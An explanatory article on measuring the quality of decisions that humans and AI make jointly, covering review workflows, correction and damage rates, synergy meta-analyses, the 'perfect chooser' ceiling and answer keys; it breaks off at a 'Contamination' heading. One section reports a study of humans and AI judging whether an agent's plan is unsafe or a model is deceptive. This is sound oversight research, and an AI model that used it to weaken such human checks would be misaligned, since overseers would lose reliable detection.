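# Measuring the Quality of Decisions Made Jointly by Humans and AI

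## What a joint decision is, and why separate scores do not predict it

A joint decision is the decision or document that results when a person reviews, edits or approves a draft from an AI system. Doctors, translators, lawyers and police officers now do part of their work this way, and the result goes out under their names. Measuring the quality of joint decisions means scoring that final result, which testing the AI or the professional alone does not do.

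Cardiologists at OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, sign such drafts every day. A phone records the consultation, software transcribes it, and a large language model drafts the visit note for the doctor to review and sign. Meijer and de Jong (2026) reported in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that the system cut documentation time by about 30% per visit in their clinic, but made mistakes that no human typist would make. One draft replaced the name of the heart drug nebivolol with the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". Another advised continuing chemotherapy when the patient had only described their cancer history. The doctors were used to signing junior colleagues' notes after a quick scan, which they found unsafe with AI drafts.

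A hospital can assess the quality of these notes by scoring what doctors write without the AI (the human alone) or the AI's unedited drafts (the AI alone). It can also score the final version, which is the note doctors sign, whether or not they changed the draft, and the only version that enters the patient's record.

Rules and professional duties often treat the signature as the safeguard. The Amsterdam doctors remain fully responsible for whatever they sign. Under SB 524, a 2025 California law, a police officer who uses AI to write a report must sign it to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true (*California SB 524*, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws). The agency must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. The digital-rights group EFF supported the bill partly because judges, defense attorneys and auditors can then see which portions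 the officer wrote and which the computer wrote. Medical researchers have seldom compared real AI drafts with the notes that clinicians finalized, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*

A signature protects people only if the signer catches errors. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that advocates of a human "last line of defense" assume people can correct the AI's failures. Sometimes people can. *For the record*, a review of voice-based documentation in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after humans reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. But other studies have found that reviewers made things worse.

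### Workflows

In the simplest arrangement, the reviewer sees the AI's answer and either approves or rejects it, as a loan officer might when the AI recommends refusing a loan. If only two answers are possible, rejecting one selects the other. But if the reviewer rejects a discharge letter or a contract clause, somebody has to replace it.

Under free editing, the reviewer can change anything, from one digit to the whole structure. How much the reviewer edits is a poor guide to what the editing achieves. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), editors made about 300 edit actions per abstract, but the measured differences between AI-written and human-written abstracts remained, and final quality did not improve.

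In a judge-first workflow, the person commits to an answer, sees the AI's answer, and then makes the final decision. This gives researchers a record of what the person thought beforehand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four possible outcomes when the two answers conflict and one is right: the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice, gives up a right answer, takes right advice, or refuses it. When the person and the AI agree from the start, the record contains no information about reliance.

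The evidence is mixed on whether judging first also produces better decisions. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarizes earlier experiments in which people who saw the AI's answer first were faster and more confident, while people who judged first were less prone to follow wrong advice. But people can cling to their own first guess. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyzed an image-classification experiment and found that judging first had lowered final accuracy, even though it brought the share of AI answers that people followed closer to the share that were right.

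Most research has studied people who see the AI's answer together with the case. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a systematic review of 105 articles, found this pattern in 67 of 131 interaction sequences. In another 28, people made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. The review covers research only up to June 2023, so it leaves out most work on long documents drafted by language models.

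### The four outcomes of review

In any workflow, the draft is either right or wrong, and so is the final version, which gives four possible outcomes. The percentages in the table come from a recidivism-prediction experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues broke down into these outcomes. The "draft" in that experiment was the AI's yes-or-no prediction.

| | Final version right | Final version wrong |
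|---|---|---|
| Draft right | Kept: 57.4% | Damaged: 10.0% |
| Draft wrong | Corrected: 4.1% | Missed: 28.5% |

The correction rate is the share of wrong drafts that review makes right. Here the AI was wrong on 32.6% of cases and participants corrected 4.1% of all cases, so the correction rate was 4.1/32.6, or about 13%. The damage rate is the share of right drafts that review makes wrong, which here was 10.0/67.4, or about 15%. The AI alone was right 67.4% of the time and participants reviewing its drafts were right 61.5% of the time, so the net value of their review was negative.

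Yes-or-no tasks make reviewers look better than they are in one respect, because overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. In a document, a reviewer can spot a wrong dose and replace it with another wrong dose. This should count as "missed", even though the reviewer noticed the original error.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on noticing and repairing errors, in which 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures, some with deliberate mistakes, and presented them as the AI's. The paper's "overcorrection" is the damage rate for flagging, and its "undercorrection" is the share of wrong figures that people let through. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure wrong, and this extra work made them flag fewer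 figures. They missed more errors but wrongly flagged fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was no worse (68% against 66% for people who only had to flag).

The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules. A reviewer's correction rate therefore depends on the mix of errors, and it can change a lot if the AI starts making different ones.

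### Terms for what can go wrong

Filling in the table requires a reference standard, which is an answer key for scoring each decision. Beck and colleagues used labels that experts produced in a two-step process. Many professional tasks have no answer key readily available.

An omission is an error in which something is missing from the draft or the final version, such as an allergy that the patient mentioned but the note leaves out. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot with 31 physicians, counted omissions as a separate type of error, alongside accidental inclusions, hallucinations (content the AI made up) and bias. Omissions are hard for reviewers to catch because, as *For the record* explains, they have to recognize what is absent, with nothing on the page to correct.

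Anchoring occurs when the AI's draft shifts the final version further than the evidence in the draft justifies. Suppose a radiologist would have measured a nodule at 14 millimeters without the draft, but sees 10 in the draft and writes 11. Some of that 3-millimeter shift may be reasonable if the AI measures well, and only the rest is anchoring.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, as when a doctor signs off on an AI's "no fracture" reading although the fracture is visible on the image. The literature also uses a broader term, over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice. A reviewer who accepts incorrect advice with no means of detecting the error has over-relied by this definition, but has not shown automation bias.

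### Why the solo scores are not enough

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomized trial in which the quality of joint decisions did not follow from how well the AI and the physicians performed separately. The language model GPT-4 scored 92% on diagnostic cases by itself, physicians without it scored 74%, and physicians with it scored 76%. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but a stronger one would not have helped these physicians much if they had used it the same way.

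The separate scores of a person and an AI are only loosely connected to the score of their joint decisions. Suppose that in 100 cases the AI alone is right on 90, the person alone is right on 85, and the joint answer is always one of their two answers. The AI makes 10 errors and the person makes 15, but these totals don't determine how many of the errors fall on the same cases.

| Cases both get wrong | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the person right | Joint answer right on |
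|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 15 | 10 | 75 to 100 |
| 5 | 80 | 10 | 5 | 80 to 95 |
| 10 | 85 | 5 | 0 | 85 to 90 |

If the person's 15 errors and the AI's 10 never fall on the same case, at least one of them is right every time. A pair that always chose the right answer would score 100, and a pair that chose the wrong one whenever they disagreed would score 75. If the AI's 10 errors all fall among the person's 15, the pair cannot beat 90, because the person is also wrong whenever the AI is. Having the person review the AI's drafts can then at best match the score from issuing them unedited, and may lower it.

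Within each row, the result depends on whose answer prevails. With no shared errors there are 25 disagreements. A person who always defers to the AI ends on 90, one who never defers ends on 85, and tossing a coin gives 87.5 on average. To beat the AI, the person has to side with the right answer in at least 16 of the 25. (A result above 85 would be augmentation, better than the human alone; a result above 90 would be synergy, better than either.)

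*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining a human's and an AI's probabilities will in some settings be less accurate than the worse of the two parties, unless the rule essentially always follows the same one. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to trusting whichever party is more confident. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability, meaning that of the cases to which it assigns 80%, 80% turn out to be "yes". A combination rule can still do badly because a party's 95% can be accurate across all cases but far off on the cases where the other party disagrees.

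The theorem does not rule out deferring to a calibrated party who is completely certain, which is always safe. One party can therefore make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. This resembles a cautious reviewer, though real reviewers are sometimes certain and wrong. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so a given rule may still work well on a particular stream of cases. Checking whether it does requires data on how both parties answer the same cases, which two separate accuracy scores do not contain.

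Overlap in the information that the person and the AI use also matters. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this overlap and focuses on correlation neglect, the tendency to treat overlapping information as independent. In the model, when the overlap is high, the best choice is always to let either the person or the AI decide alone, rather than to have the AI assist the person.

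Knowing how often people follow the AI is not enough to predict the joint score either. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no questions and a person who accepts 7 of its 10 answers. The final score is 100% if the person rejects exactly the three wrong answers, but 40% if all three rejected answers were right. A person who cannot tell which answers are wrong and rejects three at random would score 58% on average, below the 70% that comes from accepting everything.

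### When the draft changes the person's judgment

The 75-to-100 calculation also assumes that seeing the draft doesn't change the person's own judgment. This assumption often fails. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to significantly below the unaided level.

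Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found the same pattern question by question. They reanalyzed an experiment in which 1,621 people answered text-classification and logic questions, some alone and some with an AI recommendation and explanation they could not reply to. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. People with the advice still did better on average, because they followed the AI when it was right. But they achieved only 21–38% of the gain possible from always choosing the better of the human and AI answers.

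In the worked example, adopting the AI's wrong answer does not by itself take a pair below 75, because the joint answer is still one of the original two. But it does prevent the pair from reaching the top of the range. The person's 10 uniquely right answers raise the joint score only if the person keeps them after seeing the AI's draft, and in all 10 cases the draft supports a different answer.

People can also do better in conversation with an AI than separate scores would predict. Riedl and Weidmann also studied 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with one of two 2024 models. People alone averaged 55.5%. The weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 39% by itself, yet working with it raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, which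 choosing between two finished answers cannot explain. The people who did best alone did not always do best with the AI. In the subsample with the most precise measurements, the correlation between ability alone and ability with the AI was 0.64.

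## Choosing what to compare the joint result with

In the diagnostic trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than physicians without it and 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone. The result looks like a small success or a large failure depending on the comparison.

The test for augmentation compares the joint result with what the human achieves alone. This is the natural comparison where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, since a person will make the decision either way. US regulators also use it. Under the rules described in FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images have to show that it improves the performance of the clinicians who use it. Passing this test does not show that clinicians using the software do better than the software alone.

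Researchers test for synergy by comparing the joint result with that of whichever party, human or AI, did better alone. If the joint result is worse, an organization that cared only about the measured score should let the better party work alone. Most organizations also care about other things. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, point out that it may make sense to keep people involved even where the AI is more accurate on average, if they prevent rare but extremely serious errors.

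Evaluators can also compare the joint result with the best result that any combination of the human and the AI could reach. The difference shows how much the pair could still improve. A pair that scores 76% could gain 19 percentage points if the best possible score is 95%, but only 2 if it is 78%.

In drafting work, the AI-alone baseline is easy to get because the drafts already exist and someone only has to score the unedited versions. The human-alone baseline takes more work because professionals have to do the same cases from scratch.

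### Parallel groups and crossovers

In a parallel-group trial, researchers randomly assign each participant to work either with the AI or without it. In the advice experiment that Riedl and Weidmann reanalyzed, for example, 283 people answered alone and 1,338 saw the AI's answers. No participant sees the same case twice, so memory can't distort the comparison. But the two groups may differ in skill by chance, which is a serious problem when each group has only eight radiologists. And because each participant works under only one condition, the design can't show which individuals did better with the AI.

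In a crossover trial, the same people work both with and without the AI. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* describes one in which 16 readers looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans. Each reader read 15 cases with the AI and another 15 without it, then read all 30 again four weeks later with the conditions swapped. A skilled reader raises the scores in both conditions, so differences in skill mostly cancel out. If everyone reads better in the second session, that cancels out too, because half of the AI-assisted readings took place in each session. However, a reader who learns a technique from the AI in the first session may still use it when reading without the AI in the second.

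The four weeks between sessions are the washout period, which gives readers time to forget the cases. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes a gap of at least a month as common practice, but *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found washout periods ranging from one week to six months. Four of the studies it covers had no washout period. Readers in those studies gave an answer, saw the AI's output straight away, and could then change their answer.

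A study without a washout period can still be useful because it reproduces the judge-first workflow, but its readers get the AI and a second look at the image at the same time. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read each chest X-ray unaided and then read it again with software, always in that order. The study included a one-month gap, but it fell between the two versions of the software, not between the unaided and aided readings. If looking twice improves accuracy, the comparison counts that improvement as an effect of the software. A control group that looked twice without software would show how much of the gain comes from the second look.

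Reader studies like these take place outside normal clinical work. The FDA also lists a randomized trial under actual clinical conditions as an option, but warns that it may be impractical for rare diseases because it could require too many patients.

Long documents make crossovers harder, because a lawyer who has spent a day drafting a contract will probably remember it a month later. Parallel groups would avoid this problem, and so would giving each lawyer different contracts of similar difficulty in the two conditions.

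### Allowing for variation between reviewers and between cases

Suppose 10 reviewers each decide the same 50 cases. The resulting 500 decisions are not independent, because a careless reviewer makes errors on many cases and a hard case leads many reviewers into error. An analysis of whether the result would hold for other reviewers and other cases has to allow for differences among reviewers and among cases.

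The comparison depends on which cases are tested. In the experiment that Riedl and Weidmann reanalyzed, one task consisted of 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People with the AI scored 69.3%, the AI alone 65.0%, and people alone 58.2%. The original researchers reported this as synergy, but the AI was wrong on only 7 questions, so the result depends heavily on how people happened to do on those 7.

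Riedl and Weidmann fitted a crossed random-effects model, which treats both the people and the questions as samples from larger populations. It estimates how much results vary from person to person and from question to question, and widens the margin of error accordingly. In this model, the advantage over the AI was 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 9.9, so the same people might show no synergy on 20 other LSAT questions. Adding questions would have narrowed this interval much more than adding people. The calculation also kept the AI's score fixed at 65%, though new questions could change that score. On the experiment's other two tasks, which used 50 product reviews each, the synergy persisted, at 3.6 and 4.8 points.

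How researchers distribute the cases affects what they can estimate. In a fully crossed design, every reviewer decides every case, so researchers can tell a hard case from a weak reviewer. In a split-plot design, groups of reviewers get separate batches, so the same amount of work covers more cases. The prostate study divided 480 cases among 16 readers, 30 each, so each case had only one reader. When that reader gets a case wrong both with and without the AI, researchers can't tell whether the case was hard or the reader was weak.

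Published medical results often lack the detail needed to do this properly. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, included only studies in which the same readers read the same cases with and without AI. None reported paired results for individual readers and cases, so the meta-analysis had to treat the readings as independent. According to the paper, its confidence intervals are probably too narrow as a result.

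### What the experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues carried out the best-known meta-analysis of synergy. They screened 5,126 papers and found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes because many tested several conditions or outcomes.

The experiments scored performance in different units, such as accuracy, error or quality ratings. To put them on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary between participants:

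g = c × (average joint score − average baseline score) / standard deviation

The factor c is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the difference. With 20 people in each group, it is about 0.98.

If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.64 is a gain of 6.4 points. In an experiment where scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same g would be a gain of only 3.2 points. Because g measures a gain relative to the differences between people, a reader who wants to know how many errors the AI prevented needs the original scores.

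For augmentation, the meta-analysis found g = 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. For synergy, the pairs did worse on average than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone. The size of the loss depended on the task and on which party was stronger.

| Synergy in Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | g | 95% interval |
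|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions (choosing among fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation (open-ended responses) | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI stronger than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human stronger than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate how results differ depending on whether the human or the AI is the stronger party. Both tasks used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was equally accurate in both.

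| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The hotel reviews showed augmentation but no synergy. Someone who adopted the AI's answer on a random 78% of the reviews, and kept their own on the rest, would also score 69%. The score is therefore no evidence that participants could tell when the AI was wrong, though it doesn't prove that they chose at random. In the bird task, any random mixture of the two sets of answers would score between 73% and 81%, so to reach 90% people must have had some idea of when to trust the AI.

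Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who outperform the AI at a task are also better at judging when to rely on it. This is a hypothesis, since the meta-analysis did not measure this judgment. But it would fit the data, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

The meta-analysis has some serious limits:

- The AI systems are old. Few of the experiments could have used the language models that now draft documents. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the average loss already disappears when the analysis includes only the studies from 2022–23, which show no clear effect in either direction.
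- About 85% of the effect sizes come from decisions among fixed options and only about 10% from creation tasks. Drafting a discharge letter is closer to creation, and the result for creation rests on 34 effect sizes with an interval that includes zero.
- Results varied enormously. Nearly 98% of the variation between synergy results reflected real differences between experiments, as opposed to sampling error, so the average says little about any particular workplace.
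- Smaller studies tended to report larger augmentation, which may mean that disappointing small studies went unpublished. The 0.64 could therefore be too high. The synergy results did not show this pattern.

The same researchers have since addressed the first problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative AI and used AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Augmentation was similar to before, at g = 0.53. Synergy was again negative, at −0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without the outliers.

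The second figure is based on much less data than the first. Only 54 of the 451 experiments had tested the AI alone, and these may differ from the rest. Most researchers who study people working with generative AI still do not run this test, which they would need to find out whether the people are contributing. The automated method could also have introduced errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second AI agent, checking its own samples, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers.

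In the newer data, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger augmentation where the AI was stronger than the human, and larger augmentation and synergy where the two handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few for a definite conclusion. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in 2024 but were associated with larger augmentation in 2026. All of these comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain the results.

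### The perfect chooser

To judge how well a given person and AI could do together, we need to know how often one is right when the other is wrong. We can't judge this from an average loss in past experiments.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, calculate the score of a hypothetical chooser who sees the human's answer and the AI's answer to every case and always picks a right one if there is one. They use two quantities to do this. Opportunity is the share of cases on which the human is right and the AI is wrong. Risk is the share on which the human is wrong and the AI is right.

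The perfect chooser is right on every case the AI gets right, and also on the opportunity cases. The ceiling is therefore:

ceiling = AI accuracy + opportunity

Adding risk to the human's accuracy gives the same number. If the AI is more accurate overall, risk is larger than opportunity, and if the human is more accurate, opportunity is larger. Choosing between their answers can therefore improve on the better party's accuracy by at most the smaller of risk and opportunity.

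Shi and colleagues measured these quantities on tasks that resemble overseeing AI systems, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe, whether a model is being deceptive, or whether a factual answer is correct. They collected answers from 416 people, recruited online, on 3,957 items from eight datasets. They took the most common answer among three people as the human answer to each item. Unassisted human answers were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%.

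| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| Human wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The ceiling is 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. Although the two parties have almost the same score, together they could gain nearly 13 points if someone always knew which of them to believe.

A real chooser sometimes picks the wrong answer. Its accuracy is the AI's accuracy, plus the opportunity cases on which it picks the human, minus the risk cases on which it picks the human. If it picks the human on half of the opportunity cases and a quarter of the risk cases, its accuracy is 65.3 + 6.4 − 3.9 = 67.8%, and it achieves less than a fifth of the possible gain. Because risk cases are more numerous, it has to pick the human at least 1.22 times as often on opportunity cases as on risk cases to do better than the AI alone.

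The overlap in errors lowers the ceiling in this study from 87% to 78%. If human and AI errors had been statistically independent, both would have been wrong on 0.375 × 0.347 = 13% of items. In fact both were wrong on 22%, because items that are hard for people tend to be hard for the AI. The errors of two AIs overlap even more, so on these tasks people had more to add than a second AI did. On the held-out test items, pairing Sonnet with Google's Gemini gave a ceiling of 74.9%, while pairing either of them with humans gave 78.1–79.1%.

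The 12.7% should be treated with caution, partly because the researchers deliberately looked for tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, so that there would be room for improvement. Opportunity can never exceed the AI's error rate, so an AI that is right on 95% of cases leaves an opportunity of at most 5%, however good the human is.

Lucky guesses count as opportunity too. Take an AI that is right on 65% of yes-or-no questions, and pair it with a coin. The coin will be right on about half of the questions the AI gets wrong, so the opportunity is 17.5% and the ceiling is 82.5%. But nobody without the answer key could use the coin to improve on the AI. Some of the opportunity that Shi and colleagues measured is probably of this kind, since 800 of their items ask which of two responses a person preferred. (Mistakes in the answer key can create false opportunity as well.)

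The perfect chooser is therefore an upper bound. It would need to know the right answers already, and no such system exists. If this bound is barely above the AI's own score, no method of choosing between the two answers will improve much on the AI alone.

### How assistance can lower the ceiling

Besides collecting separate answers from people and the AI, Shi and colleagues collected answers from people who had help from an AI, using two methods. In the first, Sonnet produced up to three candidate answers with short reasons, shown in random order, and the person picked one. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and answered those it was confident about, and the person could edit these answers and answer the rest.

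Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But when people saw the candidate answers, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right. The pattern was the same with the smaller questions, where accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that Gemini got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on the items it got right.

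People with assistance had become more like the AI. Opportunity equals the AI's error rate times human accuracy on the AI's errors. With the candidate answers, it shrinks from 12.7% to about 7.1% (0.347 × 0.206), which lowers the ceiling from 78.0% to about 72.4%. A manager who looked only at the overall human score would see a change of less than one point.

Some details suggest why this happened. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16% of the time on the preference questions, even though they could not see which candidate Sonnet had ranked first. With the second method, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions on a dataset about cultural knowledge, so users were mostly reviewing finished answers, much as a doctor reviews a drafted note.

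These comparisons are observational. The researchers recruited people for each condition in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. The "items the AI got wrong" are those the models got wrong when they answered alone, and people did not always see those same answers. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting. The drop on wrong items is large and appears with both methods, so it is hard to dismiss, but researchers would need a randomized test for anchoring to show that the drafts caused it.

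Shi and colleagues also found and fixed two problems that could affect any comparison of people with and without AI. On one dataset, the unassisted condition at first included answers left over from earlier data collection, so it had about 7 answers per question, compared with about 3 in the assisted conditions. The most common answer among 7 people is more reliable than the most common answer among 3, so working without help looked better than it was, and the apparent effect of assistance was reversed. On another dataset, the software that read people's answers rejected any that did not follow a strict format. It rejected 25.8% of the unassisted answers but only 0.08% of those from people using the second method, whose interface enforced that format.

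### Automatic choosers

If people have trouble choosing between their own answer and the AI's, perhaps software can choose for them. Shi and colleagues tested rules for this based on how confident the human and the AI are. One rule takes the answer of whichever is more confident. Another gives an item to the human whenever the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. A third uses both confidence scores to predict how likely each is to be right.

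They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. For each one they used the rule that did best on the test items, which gives the rules an unfair advantage. Even so, the joint result was on average 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI. Some combinations gained, but most of the gains were far short of the ceiling.

The confidence scores were too weak to choose reliably between the human and AI answers. Given a random right answer and a random wrong answer from Sonnet, Sonnet states higher confidence in the right one about 73% of the time. For the human committees, whose confidence was measured by their level of agreement, the figure is 64%. Both are better than the 50% expected by chance, but the task is to tell which of two conflicting answers is right, and any rule based on confidence fails when the AI is confidently wrong. The researchers also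 had a language model read each question and decide whether a human or an AI should answer it. This method scored about 1 point below the AI alone.

Combining many answers may work better than choosing between two. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written patient cases. Groups that included both humans and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only humans or only AI systems, because humans and AI made systematically different errors that partly cancelled out. This is consistent with the No Free Lunch theorem, which covers only the worst case. But pooling requires several diagnoses per patient, and most clinics that use AI drafts have only one doctor and one draft for each patient.

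### Where the potential for synergy comes from

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the potential for synergy to two kinds of difference between people and AI. They can have different information, as when a doctor has met the patient but the AI may have seen only the scan. They can also have different capabilities, which lead them to different conclusions from the same information. If neither difference exists, both give the same answers and combining them gains nothing.

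They also split the potential into an inherent and a collaborative part. The inherent part is what a perfect chooser could gain by picking the better of the two existing answers. The collaborative part covers cases where both answers are wrong, so the pair can only succeed by producing a new one. For example, a radiologist might suspect a malignant tumor while the AI finds no cancer. After looking at the regions the AI relied on, the radiologist might correctly diagnose a benign tumor.

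Their worked example has 25 cases. The AI gets 13 wrong, the human gets 15 wrong, and 5 of these are the same cases. The AI's 13 errors are the total potential for improvement. The human alone would have been right on 8 of them (the inherent potential), and neither would have been right on the other 5 (the collaborative potential). Suppose the pair fixes 3 of the 8 and 3 of the 5, but gets 2 cases wrong that the AI had right. The pair then makes 9 errors, a net gain of 4 over the AI alone. If the AI's answers are drafts, the correction rate is 6/13, or 46%, and the damage rate is 2/12, or 17%.

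So the perfect chooser sets an upper limit only on what people can achieve by choosing between their own answer and the AI's. People who talk with an AI can sometimes do better, at least on hard questions. In Riedl and Weidmann's dialogue experiment, the people who were best at working with AI beat an estimate of the perfect chooser by 7 points on questions that both they and the AI would probably have got wrong alone, although the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 13.5.

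Hemmer and colleagues used house prices to test the effect of giving people extra information. An AI estimated the prices of 15 houses from data such as location, size and number of bedrooms. Participants made their own estimate, saw the AI's, and then adjusted it. About half also saw a photo of each house, which the AI did not have.

| Average error | Without photo | With photo |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
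| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Joint | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Perfect chooser | $120,085 | $101,110 |

Only the people with photos did significantly better working with the AI than the AI did alone. The photos raised the inherent potential, since people were closer than the AI on more houses or by larger amounts. People also realized more of that potential, 45% compared with 34% without photos. In both groups, changes that made the estimates worse cancelled part of the gain. Even with photos, people working alone were clearly less accurate than the AI, so the weaker party can still contribute to synergy if it knows something the stronger one doesn't.

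To study capability, the researchers had people classify distorted images with one of two AIs. Both AIs were wrong on about 27% of the 15 images in the experiment, and people alone were wrong on about 30%. But the researchers had trained the second AI to do well on images that people find hard. The joint error rate was 24.7% with the ordinary AI and 14.6% with the second. People realized 58% of the inherent potential with the ordinary AI and 89% with the second.

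The researchers picked these 15 images so that the two AIs would have equal scores and make different errors. The size of the improvement may therefore not carry over to other images. On the full set of test images, the second AI was less accurate than the first, with an error rate of 34% compared with 27%. A buyer who compared their solo scores on the full set would have chosen the first AI, which did worse with people in the experiment.

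## Establishing which final decisions were right

The correct answers were already known for the houses and images in Hemmer and colleagues' experiments. When they aren't known, as with a discharge summary or a contract, somebody has to create a reference standard before calculating a correction rate or a damage rate. If the standard is wrong, a good correction can count as damage, and an error that everybody missed can count as a success.

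### Sources of the answer key

Later outcomes are the strongest evidence of whether a decision was right because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) used them to score emergency-room decisions for 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A decision counted as right if the physician admitted a patient who later had an adverse outcome, or discharged one who did not. Adverse outcomes were urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, and readmission within 30 days after an initial discharge.

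Outcomes can still mislead. A sound decision can end badly through bad luck, and a decision can change the outcome used to judge it. If admitting a patient to hospital prevents their death, their survival can make the admission look unnecessary.

A decision can also match the eventual outcome for bad reasons. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 patient cases to AI systems step by step and assessed each decision. For comparison, they gave five systems the complete records of 96 hospital patients from the start, including results that did not yet exist when each decision was due. According to an AI judge, 90.9% of the intermediate decisions already named the final diagnosis, but only 41.9% were defensible given what a doctor could have known at the time.

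The next best source is an independent test, such as an endoscopy that shows whether and where a patient is bleeding. Some decisions, such as those about a contract clause, have no such test. Endoscopies are invasive and expensive, so doctors don't perform them on everyone. If only the patients who look sickest get the test, the cases with a known answer are not typical.

Most drafting work therefore needs a panel of experts. In Chen and colleagues' study, three people with clinical backgrounds independently scored each sampled decision, and the researchers took the median score. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) used five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays. The researchers scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other four, because an answer key that included the radiologist's own vote would agree with that radiologist too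 often.

A single expert is cheaper than a panel, but nobody can then tell how much of the key is one person's idiosyncratic opinion.

An AI judge is the weakest of these sources, though it can score every case. In Chen and colleagues' study, the judge, a Qwen model, rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the physicians' reference standard. Physicians confirmed an error in only 84 of 150 sampled cases that the automated audit had flagged. The results also depend on which model is the judge. In a subset of cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, the Qwen judge found at least one potentially unsafe decision in 98.0% of cases, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found one in 74.5%.

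### Contamination

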